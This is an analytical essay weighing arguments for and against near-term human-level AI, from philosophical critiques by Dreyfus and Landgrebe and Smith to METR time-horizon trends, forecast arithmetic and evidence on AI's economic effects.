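In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Hubert Dreyfus argued that human skill doesn't work like the AI of his day, which applied rules to stored facts. An experienced driver changes gear by the sound of the engine, without consulting the rule about speed that a learner follows. Dreyfus argued that people know what matters in a situation because they have bodies, needs and a culture. A programmer who tried to write this knowledge down as rules would need more rules about when each one applies, and then rules for applying those. Dreyfus concluded that programs of this kind would never match people in everyday life, which is a claim about performance.

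Dreyfus was largely right about rule-based AI. But neural networks learn from examples, so nobody has to write the rules down. He accepted that his original argument didn't apply to them, and in the 1992 edition of his book he raised a different doubt. He thought a network would generalise as people do only if it shared enough of their bodies, needs and experience.

Some critics still hold a version of this view. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, describe human intelligence as social, embodied and collective. A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, cites law professors' finding that language models decide cases more like students than like judges. The commenter explains this by saying that models learn from written judgments, while judges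 often decide for reasons they don't write down. Landgrebe and Smith go further and claim that no training data could capture practical intelligence, because it works unconsciously.

That seems too strong. Developers can record what skilled people do, even when those people can't explain it, and a robot or software agent can gather its own experience by trial and error. Whether this will be enough is uncertain, but the argument is now mostly about methods and data, which engineers can test, rather than the nature of mind.

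### Complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith have a more general reason for denying that machines could perform as people do. They argue that human beings and their surroundings are "non-ergodic", meaning that what happens to one individual over a long time can differ from the average across many individuals.

They illustrate this with a gamble described by the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The mean of these factors is 1.05, so average wealth grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins half the rounds loses about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. If everyone starts with $100, average wealth after 100 rounds is about $13,150, but a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has only 52 cents. The average is so high because a few players become extremely rich.

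Their argument about AI then goes like this:

1. People and their environments are complex systems. They evolve, depend on context, and constantly exchange energy with what is around them.
2. Such systems are non-ergodic, so new situations do not follow the same statistical distribution as past ones.
3. A model that learns from past data comes with a guarantee of good performance only if new data follow the same distribution.
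4. Therefore, no such model can match people, who respond well to new situations without preparation.

Supporters of neural networks sometimes reply with the universal approximation theorem, which shows that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs. Landgrebe and Smith rightly object that the theorem doesn't show that training will find the right network. It also assumes a fixed function to approximate.

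However, step 4 doesn't follow from step 3, because something without a guarantee of success can still succeed. People also learn from the past and have no guarantee about the future, yet they cope. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so they believe a physical process in the brain achieves this. They need to explain why no artificial process could.

Rapaport finds a similar gap in their book. He reads them as assuming that the only way to build AGI is to emulate the human brain, and that an emulation needs an exact model. But AGI only has to get results within the human range, and people manage with partial and often mistaken models of the world. The book holds self-driving cars, for instance, to the reliability of mathematical proof, which no human driver has.

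Rapaport also points out that "cannot" may mean either that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems or that no method for doing so could ever exist. Landgrebe and Smith claim that no method could exist, but their evidence mostly concerns methods known today. For the claim about the future, they cite the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Turing, by contrast, proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop.

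### A theorem about learning from human behaviour

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, do offer a proof. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation, and argue that learning to reproduce it from data would take an astronomical amount of time or data.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about how people behave and can use any machine-learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program A, no larger than some fixed size, whose behaviour is slightly more human-like than chance. In symbols, for a randomly chosen situation *s*,

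Pr[A(*s*) ∈ B<sub>*s*</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>*s*</sub>| / |B| + ε

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B<sub>*s*</sub> is the set of behaviours a person might show in situation *s*, and ε is a small margin. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 of them are human-like, a random choice would be human-like 1% of the time, so the program only has to do noticeably better than that. Dr. Ingenia's method also doesn't have to succeed every time.

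The proof links this task to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives samples of inputs paired with 0 or 1. Either a small, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size predicts them noticeably better than chance. The solver has to determine which is true, and an earlier theorem shows that no efficient method can do this in general. The proof continues:

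1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method.
2. Give it the samples from the puzzle, as if they were situations and human behaviours.
3. Test the program it produces on new samples. If the program beats chance, a perfect program exists. If repeated attempts fail, almost certainly none does.
4. This would solve the puzzle efficiently, which is impossible. Therefore, Dr. Ingenia has no such method.

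van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is extremely unlikely to resemble a human mind, and will at best be a "decoy". They are denying human-like performance, so a sound proof would be a powerful reason to reject near-term AGI.

But Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies a serious mistake in step 2. Dr. Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour. The proof assumes that the same method would work on any data a computer can generate efficiently, including data that doesn't resemble human behaviour. Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learning method can use. For example, people's chess moves obey the rules of chess.

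Guerzhoy shows that the same reasoning would "prove" that computers cannot learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, which they have done since 2012. It would also "prove" that they cannot learn even to tell bright images from dark ones.

The theorem therefore describes the worst case, which can be very different from the problems engineers face. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) gives an older example. In 1992, Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with two hidden units and one output can fit a given set of examples. NP-complete problems are thought to have no efficient general solution, yet engineers train far larger networks every day.

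To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that this kind of data is hard to learn from. The theorem leaves open whether it is hard, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that it is easy.

### The claim that AGI has already arrived

In February 2026, *Nature* published a comment in which Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that AI already has human-level intelligence. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* had made a similar claim earlier, comparing language models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but could already be programmed for general purposes. The *Nature* comment drew more replies from philosophers than the Noema essay did, and those replies show how the arguments above apply to real systems.

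Chen and his co-authors start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They then ask whether a system has enough breadth, meaning ability across many domains such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and enough depth, meaning strong performance in those domains. According to Daily Nous, they accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary and rely instead on clear cases, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

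They infer intelligence from behaviour, as people do with one another. Johnson, writing for their university, describes three levels of evidence:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation. In one test, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning.
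- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries.

The *Nature* article argues that the best models have reached the first two levels. It doesn't require the third, because hardly any humans reach it. It also rejects demands for perfection or for mastery of every field, since no individual meets them.

This last argument applies to gaps in expertise, but models also lack abilities that almost every healthy adult has, such as starting a new job and remembering next month what they learned this month. One commenter on Daily Nous compares language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, who have severe memory loss, and says that such people are still generally intelligent. That is a fair defence of calling models intelligent, but someone with that condition could not do most jobs. The *Nature* paper could therefore be right about intelligence while AGI, in the sense that most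 forecasters use, is still some way off.

#### Replies about the definition

Several critics object mainly to how the *Nature* authors use their terms. *Turing cycles* (2026) observes that they slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The philosopher Daniel Story, in a comment on Daily Nous, notes that they define AGI by human abilities but dismiss the idea that it needs a body as biased towards humans. The *Nature* authors point out that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated by radio. Story replies that the alien might be intelligent and still lack AGI by their definition, because it couldn't do the human tasks that involve movement.

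Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the *Nature* article weakens the original standard for AGI. They say AGI meant robust and flexible competence in unfamiliar settings, not success on a chosen set of tests. Feser thinks the definition is circular if "cognitive" tasks are simply tasks that require intelligence. He also thinks it is too broad to distinguish intelligence from imitation, just as defining gold as "a yellow metal" fails to distinguish it from pyrite.

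Psychologists have their own definition of general intelligence, based on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds that the debate about AGI has largely ignored it. The choice of definition doesn't change what the models can do, so it affects forecasts only by changing which milestone people are forecasting.

#### Replies about the evidence

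Quattrociocchi and colleagues also dispute the facts, saying that developers increasingly train models on benchmarks or similar material, and that the models then do worse in real settings that differ only slightly. In an experiment they describe, people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. Their verdicts often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models still gave confident answers. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that existing benchmarks don't test everything that general intelligence needs.

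These objections bear directly on forecasts, but they might not apply to better models, and some of the evidence for them is weaker than it looks. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite 2023 studies of how much of an occupation AI can do, which predate today's agents. They also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but slow adoption could produce the same figure even if the models were very capable.

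#### Replies about the nature of mind

In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) says the *Nature* article assumes functionalism, which he describes as the view that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. That view is closer to behaviourism, since a functionalist would also care about what happens inside the machine. But the criticism has some force, because the article relies mostly on behaviour.

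Salvaggio also calls it circular to build a system to produce human-like language and then treat that language as a sign of thought. This is a good objection to the Turing test. It is weaker when the evidence is a mathematical proof or working software, because success there doesn't depend on fooling anyone. Salvaggio accepts that code either runs or doesn't.

Maudlin makes a more careful version of the argument. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but should look harder if she knows that the shop also stocks convincing imitations. Similarly, Maudlin argues, people can infer intelligence from another person's behaviour because they know that the person has a human brain. The same behaviour is weaker evidence in a language model, which they know came about very differently. When another commenter asked if any performance could be enough by itself to show intelligence, Maudlin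 said no, because of the look-up table.

A functionalist can agree that the mechanism matters and suggest examining it. A commenter on Leiter Reports points to research tracing how networks pick up new patterns from a prompt, and thinks the results are hard to explain as mere blending of training examples. If models work out their answers in an organised way, they are not like a look-up table. The remaining disagreement is over how closely a mechanism has to resemble the human one.

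Feser doesn't think such research could help. He compares AI to stage magic, which the audience knows isn't real magic, however good the trick, because the performers use only ordinary methods. In his view, computers likewise respond only to the physical properties of symbols and never to their meaning. This repeats Searle's step 3, and a functionalist would reply that neurons, too, respond only to physical properties. If Feser is right, the *Nature* paper's claim about intelligence is wrong, but all the test results it cites still stand.

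### Why consciousness is a separate question

Here, a being is conscious if it has experiences, such as the feeling of pain or the look of red. General intelligence is about what a system can work out and do. The two do not always occur together. A newborn baby presumably feels pain but can solve hardly any problems, while a chess program can beat every human player and few people think it feels anything. *If AGI Is Already Here, Then This Is an Emergency of Care* (2026) notes that the *Nature* article attributes general intelligence to AI but not consciousness.

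A full account of how a system solves problems may leave open whether it has experiences. Chalmers calls this the hard problem of consciousness. Many functionalists think the right internal organisation is enough for experience. Supporters of integrated information theory hold that consciousness depends on a system's physical causal structure, so an ordinary digital computer could behave just like a person and feel nothing. The two groups disagree about whether such a computer would have moral standing, but this gives them no reason to expect it at different times.

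Some philosophers, including Searle, connect real understanding to consciousness, so that a system without experiences would not understand anything, however well it performed. But many questions about intelligence don't depend on whether a system is conscious. A commenter on Leiter Reports contrasts a skilled painter with a child who happens to make the same brush strokes. The painter shows skill because she does one thing in order to achieve another. Researchers could ask whether an AI agent represents its own actions as means to an end without first deciding whether it is conscious. And if someone thinks a particular task requires consciousness, they can name the task, and engineers can find out whether a machine can do it.

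## Whether measured trends lead to human-level AI

Forecasters who expect AGI soon usually start from a trend. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI has become steadily more capable as developers have used more computing power and done more research.
2. Computing power and research effort will keep growing for several more years.
3. AI will therefore keep improving at about the same rate.
4. At that rate, it will reach human level within about ten years.

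Step 4 needs a scale that covers both weak and strong models and marks human level. Ordinary benchmarks don't provide one, because models soon get nearly everything right and researchers switch to a harder test whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that someone who studied speech recognition scores in 2013 might have predicted the 2015 scores, but could not have foreseen the rapid gains in reading comprehension after 2016. High scores could also mean little, since by 2018 language models beat people on one reading test but were still useless for most tasks.

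METR tried to solve this problem by rating every task on how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR's graph of time horizons has become the best-known evidence for extrapolating to AGI.

### How METR measures a time horizon

For most of 2026 METR used 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Some take a person a few seconds, and 31 take eight hours or more. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that each task comes with full instructions and a result that a computer can check. Each must also be a single piece of work that people couldn't easily divide among themselves, so a thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes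 one of the long tasks, which is to write code that matches payments from different time zones and in different currencies without counting any twice. The instructions are 3,000 words long, and experts took 23 hours and 37 minutes on average.

METR measures human times by paying professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates.

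Next, METR runs each model six times on every task, checks for cheating, and fits a curve that relates success to task length. The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 50%.

The horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, depends heavily on the required success rate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists it as 17.4 hours at 50% and 3.1 hours at 80%. On a curve through those two points, the odds of success quadruple each time the task gets 5.6 times shorter, so the success rate would be 94% on half-hour tasks and 98.5% on six-minute tasks. METR doesn't publish horizons for such high success rates because measuring them would take many more short tasks, and a few broken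 tasks could distort the result.

The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average across tasks, and a model's success rate on individual tasks of that length varies widely. When GPT-5 attempted tasks close to its horizon of about two hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster, so it doesn't measure how long an agent can work by itself.

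### The trend so far

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's figures for models up to February 2026. The last two rows bring them up to date.

| Model | Released | Length of task at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
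| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

The figure for Astra comes from METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year.

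The length of tasks that AI models can complete, which METR calls their time horizon, has recently grown faster than its long-run trend. In March 2025 METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or slightly more than tripled each year. After changing its set of tasks in January 2026, METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The old tasks had given 165 and 109 days, so the choice of tasks has some effect on the trend. Epoch AI also found a clear acceleration in several other measures around 2024, when companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. But those measures lean towards programming and mathematics, and Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose answers are harder to check.

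Individual points on the graph are very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already do some of METR's hardest tasks and there were few it reliably failed. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May, METR warned that no figure above 16 hours was reliable with the tasks it had then. Estimates for a single model can still differ widely. Huxiu gave Astra's 50% horizon as 12 hours, less than a third of a working week.

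### Turning the trend into a date

To get a date, a forecaster has to choose how long a task AI must be able to complete to count as human-level. A common choice is a working year, about 2,000 hours. The number of doublings still needed is log<sub>2</sub>(2,000 / *h*), where *h* is today's horizon in hours.

| Starting point | Doublings needed | Date at 3.6 months each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
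| 50% success: 40 hours, September 2026 | 5.6 | Spring 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 80% success: 3 hours, April 2026 | 9.4 | Early 2029 | Late 2031 |

Changing the target makes little difference. If human-level AI required completing 6,000-hour tasks instead of 2,000-hour ones, it would take 1.6 more doublings, since log<sub>2</sub>3 ≈ 1.6. That would add about six months at the recent rate and eleven months at the older one. The doubling time matters more. From a starting point of three hours at 80% success, models would reach 2,000 hours by the end of 2036 unless the average doubling time lengthened to nearly 14 months.

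If the graph measures the right thing and the trend continues, AGI is near on almost any reasonable choice of numbers. Critics dispute both conditions.

### Whether the human times can be trusted

METR's January set has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the times for the other 26. Faisal reports that the human times in the November set are mostly estimates too. This looks like a serious weakness, because the longest tasks largely determine the time horizons of the best models.

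*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, tested how much errors in METR's human task times matter. METR treats each human time as exact and ignores people who tried a task and failed. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. An error as large as the typical difference between two people could move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

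A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so it would shift forecast dates by only a little over four months at the recent rate. However, the reanalysis could not rule out one bias that would affect the slope. If METR gave the harder tasks to better programmers, the measured times for long tasks are too short relative to those for short tasks, and the true doubling time is different.

Fithian (a statistician) raises a separate problem about what the human times measure.

 

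In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models without METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs to do it. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Outside that range, the assumption held up fairly well. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

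This easy stretch doesn't explain the recent acceleration, because progress was slower there. The best models took 21 months to get from 4 minutes to 40, a range mostly within the easy stretch, and then only 14 months to get from 40 minutes to 12 hours. If Fithian is right, progress since 2024 has been faster than it appears on the graph.

### Whether any length of task amounts to AGI

Marcus objects to any use of human time as a measure of difficulty. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more generally that no known scale of AI capability has equal units like those on a thermometer. A small gain in test score can reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. Claims that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting a wall" therefore depend on the chosen scale.

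An extrapolation to 2,000 hours doesn't need equal units, because it predicts a reading on METR's own scale. But forecasters still have to judge what that reading would mean, because the trend alone doesn't establish it. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) uses the trend to forecast an "automated coder", AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In April, Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought this required from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon keeps growing at its recent rate, that change brings the forecast date forward by only about six months.

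An automated coder is also much narrower than AGI. METR says its tasks resemble work that a new employee or freelancer could do without knowing the project, whereas most professionals rely on years of background knowledge. It expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus suggests a two-hour task outside software, watching a new film nobody has seen and discussing the plot sensibly.

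If AI's horizon in some other kind of work is a thousand times shorter than in software, it is ten doublings behind. If both horizons grow at the same rate, the lag is three years when they double every 3.6 months and almost six years when they double every seven months. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, but it had to use benchmarks to measure them. AGI arrives only when the slowest of the required abilities reaches human level, and some of those abilities may have no measured trend.

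### Witkin's case for ignoring the graph

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that people can learn "almost nothing" from METR's results about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers, and that the graph shouldn't change anyone's forecast. His main objection is that the tasks are artificial, but he also thinks METR timed too few people and chose them from too narrow a circle.

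METR's original paper listed several ways its tasks are easier than real ones. A computer can score every task, so few require judgment about what a good result would be. The AI doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone. It seldom has to conserve a limited resource, and a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders assessed the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

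These differences could bias the slope of the trend as well as its level. Reinforcement learning is easiest to apply to tasks whose answers a computer can check, and progress is easiest to measure on the same tasks. Skills that appear on benchmarks are therefore likely to improve faster than skills that don't.

In its November update, METR tried to measure some of the missing skills. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI that METR's researchers could use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above" the bar at designing tests, while it rated every model from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". There are still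 too few tasks of this kind to calculate a doubling time for judgment.

Witkin is right that success on METR's tasks doesn't show that AI can do someone's job. But his conclusion is too strong if models with longer time horizons also do better at real work, and there is now evidence that they do.

### What happens on real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how often the company's agents completed its own researchers' tasks without help:

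| Human time needed | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

As on METR's graph, longer tasks were harder and newer agents did better. By October, agents succeeded more often on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. Results also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

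*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the author and investor Ramez Naam, calculates 80% horizons far below METR's. The horizon is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmark trends were 33 times higher than the OpenAI figure and 41 times higher than the Google one. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project. An expert who knows the project can be up to ten times faster, so the same work counts as a much shorter task inside a company.

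A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, or 18 months at the recent rate, so it would delay AGI without making it unlikely. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

The figures in the table suggest how both sides could be partly right. Fitting a curve like METR's to OpenAI's two results for each month gives a 50% horizon that rose from about 50 minutes in March to about two and a quarter hours in October, a rate of doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. The calculation is rough because it uses just two points for each month, but it is consistent with agents quickly becoming able to do longer tasks some of the time, while becoming dependable much more slowly.

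Marcus calls a 50% success rate a low bar and says that a graph based on it doesn't address reliability, which he considers the main problem with current AI. METR replies that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar on its own tasks, so it expects the same at higher success rates. High reliability would then arrive later. On Mythos Preview's curve, the 98.5% horizon is about seven and a half doublings behind the 50% horizon, a delay of a little over two years at the recent rate. But METR's reply is weaker if reliability in real work improves more slowly than the 50% horizon, because the delay would then get longer every year.

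### Whether the trend will last

Every exponential trend in the physical world ends eventually. As the dispute between Kurzweil and Modis showed, an exponential and the early part of an S-curve look almost the same, so we can't tell from the graph how close the end is. METR uses an exponential because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity in finite time. METR does not fit an S-curve to the data because it has seen no sign of slowing, and without one, tiny changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

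The 50% horizon doubled about 12 times between GPT-3.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and it would reach 2,000 hours in fewer than six more doublings. Past doublings don't guarantee future ones, but after 12 of them it would be odd to feel certain that the trend will stop within the next six.

The best reason to expect a slowdown is the cost of step 2 of the argument. If a company has to triple its spending every year to keep up the pace, a $10 billion budget becomes $270 billion after three years. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold a year and has kept that pace into the $10 billion range. That revenue can pay for a lot of computing power, but four more years of tenfold growth would bring it to $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy. Revenue growth must therefore slow within a few years, and growth in AI spending will have to slow at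 some point after that.

Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If so, progress would probably slow when spending growth does, unless AI itself makes research much more productive. Marcus thinks a lot of the recent improvement came from connecting models to conventional software, such as programs that run and check code. He concludes that the graph doesn't show that scaling alone will continue to work. That is true, but extrapolating the trend only requires expecting developers to keep finding improvements, whether from scaling or something else.

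A slowdown would also have to come soon to rule out near-term AGI. At the recent rate, the 50% horizon reaches 2,000 hours in 2028, before funding limits are likely to take full effect. At the older rate, and with 80% success required, the horizon doesn't reach 2,000 hours until late 2031, and it is much less safe to assume that AI companies can sustain the growth for that long.

### From more code to more software

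If AI were close to doing most paid work, one might expect to see its effects in the economy. Programming is the best place to look for them, because programmers adopted AI early and their output is recorded.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. It counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues review before accepting. The number per developer did double, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise, so the extra changes weren't obviously bad. But the study covered only one company, and developers told to double their output may have split their work into smaller pull requests.

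Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied AI's effect on software development, from writing code to releasing finished software. They found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

A simple calculation shows how both figures could be accurate even if AI's code were as good as a person's. Coding activity that is 180% higher means 2.8 times as much code. Suppose that writing code is a share *s* of the work behind each release, and that AI speeds up only that part. The number of releases then grows by a factor of

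1 / (1 − *s* + *s* / 2.8)

which is 1.3 when *s* is about 36%. The rest of the work, such as deciding what to build, reviewing changes and testing, takes as long as before. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, releases would rise by only about 56%. To get much beyond that, AI would have to do the other parts too.

The calculation doesn't show that this happened. Some of the extra code may have been worthless, or developers may have used AI for projects they never meant to release. The weak growth in downloads suggests that finding users may be another bottleneck.

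### AI as a normal technology

AI has not had a large effect on GDP so far. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the best-known explanation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI, like electricity and the internet, will change the world over decades, and that people will remain in control of the process.

"AI as Normal Technology" divides the spread of AI through the economy into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and organisations start using them, and whole industries reorganise around them. A better model speeds up only the first stage. The later stages depend on how quickly people learn, firms change how they work, and regulators gain confidence, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Benchmarks mostly measure the first stage, so scores can rise quickly while industries change slowly.

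Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that benchmarks measure even usefulness very well, because benchmarks leave out the parts of a job that are hard to score. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests in METR's November update, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and said that a fuller understanding would need much more work.

Others who share this outlook give more weight to prices and sales than to test scores. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania says that people who consider AI a normal technology prefer market indicators. Not all of those indicators support his side, however. Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. That is very fast growth for a product, but the revenue is less than a hundredth of one percent of American GDP.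 Growth can be explosive for some time before it shows up in national statistics, so the absence of a large effect on GDP is weak evidence about the next few years.

The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that slow adoption is weak evidence about capability. A company may leave a capable system unused because of its contracts, its habits or its fear of being blamed for mistakes. The Faster, Please! article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* predicts that record time horizons alone won't be enough for companies to hand over their work.

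That reply works well for definitions of AGI based on mental abilities, but less well for the definition in OpenAI's charter, which is based on paid work. If companies avoid AI because it fails too often, that is evidence that it can't yet do the job.

Slow adoption can't explain the work that remains for people at OpenAI, where researchers have little reason to avoid AI out of habit or distrust. In October the median researcher there used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. When asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, researchers gave a median answer of 30% of their team's computing power. Yet those agents failed at more than half of the tasks that take a person two to four hours.

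## Whether current methods can learn and handle novelty as people do

A common explanation for such failures is that agents don't learn on the job as people do. In an essay of November 2025, Bouchard puts this difference at the centre of what is probably the sceptics' strongest technological argument. Written out in full, it goes:

1. General intelligence requires learning quickly from few examples and keeping what one has learned.
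2. Current AI systems learn slowly, from vast amounts of data, and mostly stop learning when their training ends.
3. Scaling does not change this.
4. Therefore, scaling will not lead to AGI.

Bouchard allows that new ideas could one day fix the problem, but sees no particular reason to expect them soon.

AI researchers are working on the same gaps. Besides continual learning, they want systems to be sample-efficient, which means needing little experience to reach a given level of skill. Some also want to give AI a world model, an internal model of how its surroundings respond to actions, so it can test a plan before carrying it out.

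### How slowly AI learns

Bouchard's main example is AlphaStar, which DeepMind built to play the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated many human games, then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach the top league. Bouchard deliberately overestimates human practice by supposing that professionals play 16 hours a day from birth until they are 35. That comes to 23 years of play, so people would still learn the game more than 2,500 times faster than AlphaStar.

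Slow learning is a disadvantage in StarCraft because opponents adapt. Some top players suspect that AlphaStar's win rate levelled off because it kept playing the same few opponents, who learned how to beat it while it did not change.

But the figure of 2,500 describes one system from 2019, and others have done far better. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye and colleagues, 2021) describes EfficientZero, which uses a world model to plan its moves in simple video games. After about two hours of play per game, it beat the human benchmark on the median game. An earlier system needed 500 times as much play to do about as well. Atari games are much simpler than StarCraft, though, and EfficientZero had to learn each one separately.

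The comparison with people also depends on whether it includes the model's initial training. Training a language model from scratch takes millions of books' worth of text, far more than any person reads. The trained model can then learn something new from a few examples in its instructions, an ability researchers call in-context learning. A fair test would compare that ability with an adult's ability to learn something new.

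ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games come close to such a test. When GPT-6 Astra could keep its earlier reasoning, it needed fewer actions than the median human on nearly all levels. This is strong evidence against the claim that current models always learn more slowly than people. It doesn't show that models learn quickly in an office or a hospital, where the rules are less clear-cut and feedback may take weeks.

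### Substitutes for continual learning

Training stores what a model learns in its weights, the network's adjustable values. Developers usually freeze these before release. After that, the model can still use its context, the text it is currently processing, which can hold instructions, whole books or notes from earlier work. When the software clears the context, the model loses whatever it learned there, unless a copy has been saved.

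A long context can replace some training. Google reported in 2024 that its Gemini 1.5 model learned to translate into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, from a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences. It did about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Later that year, *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock et al., 2024) found that almost all the benefit of such a book came from its example sentences and hardly any from its explanations of the grammar. The models tested had learned from examples, much as they do in training.

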